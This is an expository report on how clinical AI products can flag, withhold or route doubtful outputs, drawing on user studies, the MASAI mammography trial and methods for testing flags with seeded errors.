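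Some participants saw plain answers. For others, the tool colored a measurement red if the model had given it a probability of 50% or less, and one version also colored the remaining measurements green. The researchers set up the third task so that the first answer was likely to contain a wrong measurement with a low probability. The right vehicle was chosen by 26% of participants who saw plain answers, 53% of those who saw red highlights, and 58% of those who saw red and green.

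People improved mainly by searching again. Among those who saw highlights and asked for the full comparison in their first search, 5 of 24 searched again on the second task, where answers were usually correct, and 15 of 31 did so on the third. Without highlights, 2 of 19 searched again on each task. The highlights prompted checking, but about half of the people who saw them on the third task still accepted the first answer.

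The design of this test favored highlighting. The researchers gave the model the correct measurements for every later search, so one more search was usually enough to fix the error. They also chose an error the model was uncertain about. A wrong number that the model gave with high probability would have been green, or unmarked in the version that used only red.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, got a less encouraging result for highlights. They gave 400 online workers two logic questions from the LSAT, the entrance exam for US law schools, and two photographs of jars whose beans they had to count by eye. Participants answered each question alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. The researchers varied both the quality of the advice and its presentation:

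- plain advice
- advice with a fixed disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information"
- advice with uncertain words in red or pink
- an argument for the answer that left the answer itself implicit

The table covers the logic questions, and only cases in which the advice differed from the participant's first answer.

| Presentation | Took the advice when it was right | Rejected the advice when it was wrong |
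|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 44% |
| Fixed disclaimer | 71% | 56% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| Answer left implicit | 58% | 63% |

Highlighting helped people reject bad advice, but they also seemed to reject more good advice. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the balance between the two, but none of the designs did so for the jars.

The fall from 66% to 52% with highlighting could be due to chance. If it is real, it would matter a great deal for a product that is usually right. Suppose only 5% of the advice that conflicts with a reader's first answer is wrong. Readers would then make the right choice in about 65% of conflicts with plain advice (0.95 × 0.66 + 0.05 × 0.44), about 53% with highlighted words, and about 70% with the disclaimer.

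The disclaimer may not keep working if it appears under every medical answer. Participants saw it four times, in a session that typically lasted about ten minutes. Bo and colleagues warn that users may learn to ignore it, and suggest it may work best for new or occasional users. A clinician who asks 39.5 questions a month, the OpenEvidence average, would see it 474 times in a year.

### Why the results for highlights differ

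Both experiments colored text by token probability, so the highlighting method explains little of the difference. The options participants had after seeing a highlight explain more. A car buyer who saw a red number could run another search and find the right one. Participants in the logic experiment were not allowed outside help, so when they saw red words they could only reason further or trust the advice less, and trusting it less is a mistake whenever the advice is right.

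The highlights also differed in how closely they matched the errors. A cargo measurement is either right or wrong, and the number in red was often the one that needed checking. In a logical argument, a low probability may reflect only a choice of wording, so the color can draw attention to correct text while the faulty step is not highlighted.

A citation flag is more like the highlights in the car experiment, because it marks a specific claim that readers can check against the source. In the two routine car tasks, where the answers were mostly correct, people with and without highlights did about equally well. This suggests that a flag won't necessarily make readers reject correct claims if they can check those claims quickly.

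### Sources, explanations and contradictions

A link is the usual way to let readers check. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested how much links help. They gave 308 US adults eight hard factual questions, each with an answer from a fictional AI that was wrong half the time. The researchers varied whether an answer came with an explanation, links to sources, or both.

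| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Sources only | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation only | 78% | 83% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

Links alone lowered agreement with wrong answers by ten percentage points. Explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong. Medical products usually supply an explanation, so the more realistic comparison is between explanations without links and explanations with them, where agreement with wrong answers fell from 83% to 77%.

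Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but did not use them. Participants chose whether to click, so part of that gap may reflect differences between people who check sources and people who don't. Although the sources were real and generally accurate, nearly two thirds of the people who opened one still answered incorrectly. Participants also spent about twice as long on a question when they opened a source (2.1 minutes against 1.1).

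Contradictions inside an answer had a larger effect than links did. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One put more than two thirds of South Americans in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants agreed with 70% of the self-contradicting answers and 83% of the wrong answers with consistent explanations. Kim and colleagues did not assign the contradictions at random, so those three questions may have been easier for other reasons. The finding still supports placing a claim directly beside the passage that contradicts it, so that the reader doesn't have to notice the conflict unaided.

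Explanations may help specialists more than lay people. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* describes a randomized experiment in which 101 US radiologists each assessed 20 cases. Step-by-step reasoning improved their accuracy most, while a list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong advice. A radiologist can check each step against the scan, but a surgeon reading about an unfamiliar heart drug may be in much the same position as the people answering trivia questions.

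### Interrupting the reader

A pop-up puts a warning on the screen in front of the reader, while a passive message lets the reader carry on. The Seoul hospital where doctors overrode more alerts after the first year used passive messages. Cha and colleagues describe a line, colored red, orange or blue by seriousness, that appeared under the prescription while the doctor typed and disappeared if the doctor corrected the order.

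Doctors there overrode 61.9% of alerts, toward the low end of the 49% to 94% range in earlier reports. The display may be part of the reason, as Cha and colleagues suggest, but the hospital had no pop-ups to compare it with. Overrides also rose later, even though the alerts did not interrupt doctors. An alert counted as overridden whenever the doctor left the order unchanged, so the records don't show whether the doctor disagreed with the message or never saw it.

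A pop-up fixes only the problem of seeing. In the four-step illustration of the levofloxacin warning, physicians caught the error through the warning about 25% of the time. If everyone saw the mark instead of 80%, the figure would rise to 31.5%:

1.00 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.315

But people often close pop-ups by reflex. If the interruption lowered the share who attend to the warning from 50% to 40%, the result would fall back to about 25%, and every reader would have lost time.

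It makes sense to keep most flags passive and to interrupt only when the error could do serious harm, the detector is rarely wrong and the reader is about to act. For levofloxacin, that moment is when the physician signs the order. A program can then check the dose and her patient's creatinine clearance of 38 against the drug label. It would interrupt her only if the dose was wrong, so a physician who already knew the right threshold could order without interruption.

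### Making the reader think first

Cognitive forcing is a design that makes people think before they accept an answer. The product might ask a physician to record a diagnosis before it shows its own, or delay its answer for a few seconds. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested the idea with AI advice in 2021.

Every participant in the logic experiment answered before seeing the advice. When plain advice was wrong and conflicted with their answer, participants still switched to it 56% of the time, so giving an answer first is evidently not enough to make people defend it. No group skipped that step, so how much it helped is unknown.

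Leaving the answer implicit was a stronger form of forcing because participants had to work out what the argument supported. They rejected more bad advice but took much longer. In the jar task, they had to finish the calculation themselves, and many ignored the advice instead. Use of good advice fell from 91% to 67%, counting any move toward the AI's number as use.

A step that takes 30 seconds on each of 39.5 questions a month uses about 20 minutes, a fifth of the 100 minutes assumed earlier for checking citations. If the product required the step only for the 12 or so flagged answers, it would take about six minutes.

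Having physicians record their own view first suits diagnosis, where they have usually formed an opinion, but not dose lookups, where they often have no answer to record. For a drug that the kidneys clear, the product could instead prompt for the patient's creatinine clearance before it shows the dose. Entering the number takes a few seconds, reminds the physician to consider kidney function, and lets a program compare the number with the drug label.

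### When unmarked text looks checked

A flag also affects how people read the text around it. If a product marks one sentence in an answer as doubtful, a reader may reasonably conclude that it has checked the others and found them sound. That is often untrue. In the SpanUQ test by Zhang and colleagues, after the most doubtful fifth of claims were removed, about one in ten of the rest was still wrong.

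The best measurement of a related effect comes from a study of marks that point to supporting facts. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had LLMs color the key facts in a question and the places where the answer used them. They asked 63 students to judge whether answers to arithmetic and reading questions were right, with up to two minutes for each. Half the answers in the test set were wrong.

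| | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 62 seconds | 47 seconds |
| Right answers accepted | 79% | 84% |
| Wrong answers spotted | 72% | 55% |

With highlights, the students worked faster and recognized more of the right answers, but they missed many more of the wrong ones. The highlights made an answer look well grounded even when its reasoning was faulty. A product that colors the words a source supports, or puts a green tick beside each citation it has checked, could have the same effect.

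Nguyen and colleagues point out that LLMs are usually right, so the highlights should still raise the share of answers that people judge correctly. The arithmetic supports this. If 50 of 1,000 answers were wrong, students with highlights would wrongly reject about 54 fewer right answers but miss about nine more wrong ones (23 instead of 14). The highlights would therefore do more harm than good if missing an error is more than about six times as harmful as doubting a right answer, which is easily true when the error is a dangerous dose.

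Flags on doubtful text differ from these highlights, and the experiment did not measure how people read the text between flags. Suppose clinicians catch 30% of errors when no flags are shown and 70% of the errors that are flagged, and the detector flags 39% of errors, as estimated for the cardiology verifier. The share of all errors they catch then depends on how carefully they read the unflagged text.

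| Errors caught in unflagged text | All errors caught |
|---|---|
| 30% (no change) | 46% |
| 15% | 36% |
| 5% | 30% |
| 0% | 27% |

If the flags make clinicians half as good at finding unflagged errors, most of the benefit disappears. If clinicians stop checking unflagged text, they catch fewer errors than they would with no flags.

A product can reduce this risk by stating what it checked. A line such as "5 of 6 citations match their sources; fit with this patient not checked" takes a few seconds to read and changes from answer to answer. The product should also distinguish claims that passed a check from claims that no program could check, for example because the source was behind a paywall. If both are left unmarked, the reader may treat them alike.

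Green marks need particular caution. In the car experiment, adding green to red made no clear difference, but the key task was designed to produce errors marked red, so the experiment could not show what people do when a wrong number is marked green.

### One citation flag, written badly and well

An 84-year-old woman has atrial fibrillation, weighs 71 kg and has a creatinine of 1.0 mg/dl. Her doctor asks an AI product for the dose of apixaban. The answer recommends 2.5 mg twice daily for patients aged 80 or over and cites the US drug label. The label gives a standard dose of 5 mg and reduces it only if the patient meets at least two of three criteria: age, low weight and high creatinine. This patient meets only the age criterion, so half the standard dose could leave her poorly protected against a stroke.

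A badly written flag puts an orange triangle at the end of the paragraph. When the doctor hovers over it, she sees:

> Confidence: 62%. AI-generated content may contain errors. Please review carefully and verify against the original source.

The triangle does not show which sentence is in doubt. The doctor cannot tell whether 62% is low for this product, or whether it refers to the dose, the citation or the whole paragraph. The rest of the message would fit any answer, so it reads like a general warning. She has to search a long label to learn more.

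A better flag underlines the words "aged 80 or over" and shows this beside them:

- **Answer:** 2.5 mg twice daily if aged 80 or over
- **Cited label:** 2.5 mg twice daily if at least two apply: aged 80 or over, weight 60 kg or less, creatinine 1.5 mg/dl or more
- **Problem:** the answer treats age alone as enough
- **This patient:** aged 84, 71 kg, creatinine 1.0 mg/dl (today)

The doctor can read this in about 20 seconds. The underline shows her where to look, and the last line shows why the difference matters for this patient. A link opens the label at the right passage, and a button lets her report a wrong flag, which gives the team a record of false alarms.

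The flag has no one-click option to change the order to 5 mg, because the verifier may be wrong and the doctor should see the evidence first.

The line about the patient can mislead too. If the record contains no weight, a program might leave it out, and the doctor could assume that low weight is not an issue. The flag should instead show "weight not recorded", because an 84-year-old patient who weighs 58 kg would meet two criteria and need the lower dose after all.

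## Withholding doubtful outputs or sending them to another reader

Even a well-written flag takes a doctor about 20 seconds to read. A product can save that time by keeping a doubtful output off the screen or by sending it to someone with more time or expertise. It can also correct the output before showing it, although the rewriting model in the cardiology experiment added new errors.

### The reliability score and the threshold

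In selective prediction, the system scores the reliability of each output, with signals like those used to place flags, and displays only outputs that score above a threshold. When an output is hidden, the user makes the decision without it. A higher threshold hides more errors but also more correct outputs.

A fixed threshold doesn't adjust for the reader's accuracy. If a prediction has a 70% chance of being right, it makes sense to hide it from a specialist who would be right 90% of the time, but not from a novice who would be right 60% of the time. Learned deferral trains a program on past cases to estimate whether the AI or the clinician is more likely to be right, and the program leaves the case to the clinician when she is.

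CoDoC, a system that Google published in 2023, decides whether to accept an AI's reading of a medical image or defer to a clinician. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023), in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, explain that for each past case it needs the AI's confidence that disease is present, the clinician's reading and the true diagnosis. From a few hundred cases, it learns at which confidence scores the AI is more accurate than the clinician. It typically accepts the AI's reading when the score is very low or very high, and defers to the clinician in between. On a set of UK mammograms (breast X-rays), CoDoC reduced false positives by 25% without missing more cancers. In simulations, it cut the number of cases a clinician had to read by two thirds.

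All of this testing used historical data, from clinicians who had read the images without being told that an AI had passed them the case. The simulations therefore assume that being told this would not change how they read.

### What clinicians do when a prediction is missing

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, tested that assumption on 259 clinicians from nine US states. The cases came from 45 real patients with acute respiratory failure. Each clinician diagnosed and chose treatments for three patients without AI and six with it, judging whether pneumonia, heart failure and COPD (a chronic lung disease) were each contributing. An AI model scored the likelihood of each cause from 0 to 100. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score and the other 134 to see the words "the model defers to you" in place of the unreliable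 scores.

The researchers chose the unreliable predictions by hand instead of building a system to find them. They hid 28 of the model's 135 predictions, of which only about 10% were correct. Everyone assigned the other 107 cases with AI saw the predictions, which were 91% accurate. Choosing by hand separates clinicians' reactions from the mistakes of a real reliability score, but a real score would hide more good predictions and show more bad ones. The table covers only the 28 unreliable predictions.

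| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Correct treatment decisions | 64% | 53% | 58% |
| Missed diagnoses, when the condition was present | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| False diagnoses, when the condition was absent | 27% | 43% | 21% |

Hiding the bad predictions recovered most of the lost diagnostic accuracy and about half of the lost treatment accuracy. But clinicians also missed more than they did with no AI. Missed diagnoses rose by 18% in relative terms (from 39% to 46%), and missed treatments rose by 35%. Only the increase in missed treatments was statistically significant.

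Bad predictions seemed to reduce the accuracy of nurse practitioners and physician assistants more than that of physicians. Nurse practitioners' and physician assistants' accuracy fell from 72% to 51% when they saw the predictions and recovered to 66% when the predictions were withheld. Physicians' accuracy fell from 65% to 59% and recovered to 63%. The study was too small to test this difference between the groups, but the difference matters for products like OpenEvidence, where nurse practitioners and physician assistants ask more questions than physicians do.

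### Why silence can look like a negative result

When the predictions were hidden, clinicians made fewer false diagnoses but missed more real ones, as if they had become more inclined to answer "no". They may have taken "the model defers to you" as a sign that nothing was wrong. If the screen shows a score of 85 for pneumonia and none for heart failure, the missing score can look like a low one. Unmarked text can falsely reassure readers in a similar way.

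The clinicians had been warned against this reading, and before continuing they had to answer a question confirming that a deferral meant the tool might or might not suspect the condition. Jabbour and colleagues suggest two other explanations. The causes with scores may have come to mind more easily than the one without. Deferral may also have made cases seem harder, which pushed clinicians into slower and more error-prone reasoning. Clinicians did rate the cases as slightly harder (1.27 against 1.17 on a four-point scale). Greater perceived difficulty might explain extra mistakes, but not why false diagnoses fell while missed ones rose.

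A clearer message might help, such as "Heart failure: not assessed. This is not a negative result." The study didn't test other wordings, and the knowledge check suggests an explanation alone may not be enough. A product could also hide all three scores whenever one is unreliable, which would remove the contrast but withhold some good advice.

Deleting a doubtful claim from a written answer can leave a gap that the physician doesn't notice. If a product deletes an incorrect levofloxacin dosing threshold, for example, the remaining paragraphs still look complete, and the physician may order the standard dose. It would be safer to replace the deleted sentence with the relevant passage from the drug label and a note that the product could not confirm its own summary.

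### How precise the hiding has to be

The same experiment gives a rough idea of how often a hidden prediction has to be a bad one. Showing clinicians the accurate predictions raised their accuracy from 80% to 85%, so hiding one of those costs about 5 percentage points. Hiding an unreliable prediction gains 8 points (from 56% to 64%). If q is the share of hidden predictions that are unreliable, hiding improves accuracy when

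8q > 5(1 − q), or q > 38%

SpanUQ, the probe that rates individual claims, would meet that standard, because 51% of the claims in the fifth it rated most doubtful were wrong. Models' stated confidence, at 27%, would not meet it, and neither would the example detector, with a PPV of 30%. These figures come from different tasks, so the comparison is only a guide. It also assumes that clinicians do as well after a needless deferral as they do with no AI.

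The calculation treats missed and false diagnoses as equally bad. Almost all of the benefit of hiding bad predictions came from fewer false diagnoses (21% instead of 43%), while missed diagnoses stayed about the same (46% instead of 44%). Hiding predictions this way may not help when the main danger is missing the condition.

### Deciding which scans get a second radiologist

A product can also direct doubtful cases to an additional reader. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram, although only about 5 women in 1,000 turn out to have cancer. The MASAI trial in Sweden tested whether an AI risk score could decide which scans need the second radiologist. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe the procedure:

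1. The AI gives each scan a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist reads each scan that scores 1 to 9, and two read each scan that scores 10.
3. The radiologists see the score. For scans that score 8 or more, they can also see marks on suspicious areas, after a first look without them.
4. The radiologists decide whether to recall the woman for more tests.

An interim analysis counted the cancers found at each level of risk among the first 40,000 or so women in the AI group.

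| Risk score | Radiologists per scan | Scans | Cancers found | Scans per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 1 | 30,464 | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 1 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

Scans that scored 10 made up 7% of the total and contained 85% of the cancers found. Lång and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which a second reader found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women, or roughly 9% more at this trial's detection rate. If that 9% held at every score, second readings would have found about 18 more cancers among the scans scoring 10, or one per 160 readings, and three or four more among all the scans scoring 1 to 9, or about one per 11,000.

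*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports results for all 105,915 women in the analysis. Radiologists found 338 cancers in the AI group (6.4 per 1,000 women) and 262 in the group with standard double reading (5.0 per 1,000). The false-positive rate was not significantly higher in the AI group. Radiologists needed 61,248 readings in the AI group, 44% fewer than the 109,692 in the other group. At the 50 readings an hour that Lång and colleagues assume, this saved about 970 hours.

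The trial used AI both to assign readers and to show them scores and marks. Removing second readers would not by itself find more cancers, so the extra detections probably came from the scores and marks. A team that used AI only to assign readers might save time without finding the extra cancers.

### Cancers that appeared between screenings

Fewer readings would not be worthwhile if more cancers went undetected, so the trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening but before the next one is due. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports final rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it.

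Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 12% fewer interval cancers with AI (82 against 93). However, the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial does not establish a reduction. It was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, which it narrowly did. This result strongly supports using AI to reduce the number of readings, but it gives weaker support to the claim that AI leads to fewer missed cancers.

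Some of the extra cancers found at screening might never have caused harm. The AI group had 68 in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue, compared with 45 in the other group. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how many women received unnecessary treatment.

The threshold also leaves only one reader for some scans of women who are later diagnosed with cancer. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a study of Norwegian screening, found that only about 45% of interval cancers had received the top score at the earlier screening. Under MASAI's rule, one radiologist would have read the remaining scans. But the original readers had not detected those cancers, so a second reader might not have helped.

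MASAI took place at one center, with one AI product and mostly experienced radiologists. A much larger British trial began recruiting in November 2026. According to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*, nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites will take part, and at least one specialist will still see every scan.

Sending work to another reader suits tasks that can wait, such as reading scans or checking discharge summaries. It is less useful to a physician who needs a levofloxacin dose within a minute. It also uses someone else's attention. In an earlier example, a clinician received 53 citation flags a month. A pharmacist who took over the flags of 30 such clinicians would have 1,590 to check each month, which would take 53 hours at two minutes each.

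### When a human check improves the result

In the MASAI trial, radiologists read even the lowest-risk scans. At 50 readings an hour, they spent about 600 hours on the scans scoring 1 to 7 and found six cancers, or one per 100 hours. A hospital could reasonably ask whether radiologists would save more lives by spending those hours on other work.

The radiologists had information that the AI lacked. Of the 440 women they recalled from the scans scoring 1 to 9, 114 had reported symptoms, such as a lump. The radiologists also prevented many unnecessary recalls among the 490 women whose scans the AI marked as extra high risk. They recalled 189 of these women, 136 of whom had cancer. Recalling all 490 automatically would have sent another 301 women for tests.

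In general, a reviewer can both correct wrong outputs and spoil right ones. Review reduces the total number of errors when

e × d > (1 − e) × s

where e is the error prevalence, d is the share of errors the reviewer corrects and s is the share of correct outputs she makes wrong. Suppose she corrects a third of errors. If 5% of outputs are wrong, review helps as long as she spoils fewer than about 1.8% of the correct ones. If 1% are wrong, she has to spoil fewer than about 0.34%. A better AI therefore leaves less room for a careless reviewer.

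Clinicians sometimes overrule correct advice. In a study by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians were 80% accurate without AI and 85% to 86% accurate when shown predictions that were 91% accurate, so they would have done better by accepting every prediction. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a larger gap in a randomized trial of diagnostic reasoning, where physicians scored 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial's scores do not show how often physicians rejected a correct answer from GPT-4, since some may not have asked it the right question.

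Counting how often clinicians accept or reject advice can also miss what they contribute. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) points out that clinicians may follow only part of a recommendation, or respond to a wrong one by ordering a test that helps the patient. Written cases that end with a diagnosis do not capture these contributions.

### Physicians' answers and the rare grave error

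AI products can now outscore physicians on clinical questions. In April 2026, OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, a test of 525 conversations about patient care, documentation and medical research. An AI grader awards points using criteria written by physicians. OpenAI's ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 59.0, while physicians with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*.

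OpenAI built the test, but the 15.3-point gap between ChatGPT for Clinicians and the physicians is too large to dismiss as noise. Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, ran their own company's system on the same 525 cases and estimated a sampling error of about 2.3 points. Changing the AI grader moved their score by about 3 points. Longer answers can also sway an AI grader, but according to *InclusionMed* (2026), the benchmark's scoring adjusts for length.

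OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that physicians rated answers from GPT-5.5 Instant above answers written by other physicians, across 3,500 reviewed responses. The model also missed fewer signs that a patient needed urgent care.

These results weaken the argument that a physician should review an AI's answer because she would have written a better one. But the physicians in both comparisons wrote their own answers rather than reviewing the AI's. A reviewer who writes worse answers on average can still catch a mistake if she knows something the AI does not.

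An average score is also a poor measure of rare, grave errors. On a test of 525 cases, an answer that falls from full marks to zero lowers the average by only 0.19 points. A product could recommend a fatal dose for one patient and still score higher than its predecessor if its other answers were slightly better. HealthBench Professional deliberately includes many hard cases, so its scores don't show how often such errors occur in ordinary use.

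Before releasing ChatGPT for Clinicians, OpenAI had doctors try it in their everyday work. They rated 99.6% of the responses in 6,924 conversations safe and accurate. If each conversation is counted as one response, about 28 were unsafe or inaccurate, not counting any errors the doctors missed. Suppose clinicians reviewing the responses caught a third of those 28 and wrongly changed 1% of the sound ones. They would correct about nine responses and spoil about 69. Review would then be worthwhile only if the errors it corrected were, on average, more than about seven times as harmful as those it introduced.

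A fatal dose easily meets that test, but a clinician may not catch it. The junior clinicians who looked for hallucinations in GPT-4o's answers were no better at finding them when the stakes were higher. A product can make better use of a clinician by asking for a fact that only she is likely to know. Before giving a levofloxacin dose, for example, it could ask whether the patient's kidney function has changed since the last blood test.

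## Testing the design before release and monitoring it in use

Whether a flag works depends partly on things its designers can at first only guess, such as how often clinicians will heed it and how carefully they will read the unflagged text. The team can measure these before release by running a simulation in which clinicians work through realistic outputs containing seeded errors, which are mistakes planted to see whether users catch them.

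### Building the simulation

A basic version has five steps:

1. Collect several hundred outputs from the product, and have clinicians check them against their sources and correct any mistakes.
2. Plant errors in some of the outputs, including omissions, and have clinicians grade how much harm each error could do.
3. Run the product's own detector on all the outputs and store its flags.
4. Randomly assign clinicians to two arms. Both arms see the same outputs and the usual general warning, but only one sees the flags.
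5. Give everyone a realistic workload and time limit, then compare what they sign or send with the correct version.

Seeded errors should resemble the product's real ones, so errors that users have already reported are a good source. A levofloxacin threshold of 30 in place of 50 would work well because it looks like the text around it. An error as odd as the *Doctor Who* line in the radiology test is easy to spot and would make readers seem more careful than they are. The team also needs a few dozen errors, so that each clinician can see a different handful. If everyone sees the same four, as in Biro's test of drafted messages, the result may depend on which four were chosen.

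If a team flags every seeded error by hand, its test simulates a detector that never misses. Suppose clinicians catch 35% of errors unaided and 70% of flagged ones. A perfect detector would raise the catch rate to 70%. A detector that flags 39% of errors, as the cardiology verifier did, would raise the catch rate only to about 49% (0.39 × 0.70 + 0.61 × 0.35), even if clinicians read the unflagged text as carefully as before.

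Planted errors may also be unusually easy to find for detectors that compare a model's repeated answers. If the product's model knows the right threshold, its repeated answers will disagree with the planted one, but an error the model made itself may recur in every answer. The team should therefore measure the detector's sensitivity separately on the product's own errors.

A team can set the time limit for testing from product logs. If users typically spend a minute on an answer, the team should test the flag with a one-minute limit and interruptions about other patients.

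The simulation should report five results separately.

| Result | Why it needs its own figure |
|---|---|
| Flagged errors caught | Shows whether the flag works on the errors it marks |
| Unflagged errors caught | May fall if readers assume that unmarked text is sound |
| Omissions caught | The output contains no wrong text for readers to notice |
| Correct text wrongly changed | May rise if readers believe false flags |
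| Time per output | More catches may come at the cost of much slower work |

For the two rows on flagged and unflagged errors, the team should sort errors by whether the detector flagged them and compare the same errors in both arms. Otherwise the team may credit the flag for catching errors that were easy to catch without it.

Clinicians can catch more errors overall with a detector's flags while catching fewer of the errors the detector misses. Suppose a test includes 100 errors and the detector flags 40 of them. Without flags, clinicians catch 35 errors, including 21 of the 60 that the detector missed. With flags, they catch 28 of the 40 flagged errors but only 12 of the other 60. The total rises from 35 to 40, but clinicians miss nine more of the errors that only they could have found.

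Small changes in how people treat correct text also matter, because most text is correct. If 50 of 1,000 outputs contain errors, raising the catch rate from 35% to 60% removes 12 or 13 more errors. But if false flags also lead clinicians to introduce errors into 2% of correct outputs instead of 1%, that adds nine or ten errors.

### Why errors in half the cases give a flattering result

Qazi and colleagues planted errors in half the recommendations in both of their trials. This let them test each physician on several errors in a short session, but the results overstate how well clinicians will catch errors when errors are rare. People who keep finding errors expect more and keep looking. When errors are rare, people are more likely to miss each one, which is called the low-prevalence effect.

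The flags also seem more trustworthy in the test than they will in use, because errors are more common in the test, which makes PPV much higher. Clinicians using the product may therefore learn that most flags are false alarms, even though those in the test learned that a flag usually marks a real problem.

Nobody has a reliable formula for converting one result into the other. A team could estimate the difference by randomly assigning some clinicians to a set with errors in half the outputs and others to a set with errors in 5%. A less demanding option is to start each session with a long run of correct outputs and analyze the first error separately, because the clinician hasn't yet learned that the set contains errors.

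### How many clinicians the test needs

Suppose the team expects flags to raise the catch rate from 35% to 60%. It wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large (80% power), and a 5% chance of finding a difference if there is none (5% significance). A reading is one clinician's encounter with one seeded error. The number of independent readings needed in each arm is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

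Here p₁ and p₂ are the two catch rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level, and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power. So n = 7.84 × (0.2275 + 0.24) ÷ 0.0625, or about 59.

Readings by the same clinician are not independent, since a careful reader tends to catch more errors overall. With m errors per clinician and a correlation of ρ between their readings, the team has to multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For four errors each and a correlation of 0.2, the multiplier is 1.6. Each arm then needs about 94 readings, or 24 clinicians, for a total of 48 clinicians.

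The number rises steeply if flags help less than expected. The table assumes an unaided catch rate of 35% and four errors per clinician.

| Catch rate with flags | Independent readings per arm | Clinicians per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 59 | 24 |
| 50% | 167 | 67 |
| 45% | 373 | 150 |

Testing a detector that flags only 39% of errors, and so raises the overall catch rate to about 49%, would require roughly 77 clinicians per arm. A smaller team could test only whether flags help clinicians catch the flagged errors, and then calculate the overall effect from the detector's sensitivity. The test would still need enough unflagged errors to show whether clinicians check those less.

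Testing at a realistic error rate takes more of clinicians' time, because if 5% of outputs are wrong, a clinician has to read an average of 20 outputs to encounter each error. The next table assumes two minutes per output and the original rise from 35% to 60%.

| Errors per clinician | Outputs each | Clinicians per arm | Time each | Total time per arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 59 | 40 minutes | 39 hours |
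| 2 | 40 | 36 | 1 hour 20 minutes | 48 hours |
| 4 | 80 | 24 | 2 hours 40 minutes | 64 hours |
| 8 | 160 | 18 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 96 hours |

Recruiting more clinicians for shorter sessions takes less of their time in total. It also avoids measuring how people read after two hours of testing, which is relevant only if the product's users work through queues for that long.

If each clinician read half the outputs with flags and half without, the study would need about 24 clinicians instead of 48, because the team could compare each clinician's results with and without flags. But a clinician who is used to flags may treat later, unflagged outputs as already checked. Separate groups are safer when the team wants to know how flags affect the way clinicians read unmarked text.

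### Running the detector silently

The team can run the detector on live outputs and store the results before showing anyone its flags. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, raised a similar idea in an August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes it as "shadow deployment", in which a device operates in a live workflow without affecting patient care. The idea is only an option for now, as FDA's notice, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, states that the paper is not guidance and does not change policy.

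Running the tool silently for a month shows how many flags each clinician would have received, and reviewing a sample of those flags lets the team estimate their PPV at the real error prevalence. If the average clinician would have seen 53 flags but has time for 20, the team can raise the cutoff before release. The team still needs the simulation because a silent run can't show how clinicians respond to the flags.

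### What the logs show and hide

After release, the product's logs provide a lot of data about how people use it but little about whether they are right.

| Measure | What it can show | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Flags opened | Whether readers notice flags and attend to them | Whether they judged the claim correctly |
| Overrides | Which flags led to no change | Whether the claim was right after all |
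| Edits | What readers changed | The errors they left in |
| Time on page | Answers that nobody had time to read | Whether the reader was reading or on the phone |

Logs are better evidence that checking did not happen than that it did. A physician who signs a 600-word draft after four seconds cannot have read it, but one who leaves it open for four minutes may have been talking to a nurse instead of reading.

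Edits seem more informative because they record real changes to the text. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared AI drafts with the final versions of 200 visit notes by 73 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine. A program aligned each pair word by word and found 1,804 insertions, deletions and replacements. Eight coders then sorted the 713 edited passages by what had changed.

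Most edits concerned clinical content. Of the edited passages, 40.0% involved tests, procedures and orders, 30.3% involved symptoms and 27.3% involved medications, while only 7.2% involved changes of tone or certainty. In one example, a clinician corrected "one pump" of an epilepsy drug to 500 mg. These edits suggest that clinicians do more than polish the style of AI notes, although the coders agreed only moderately with one another (κ = 0.57).

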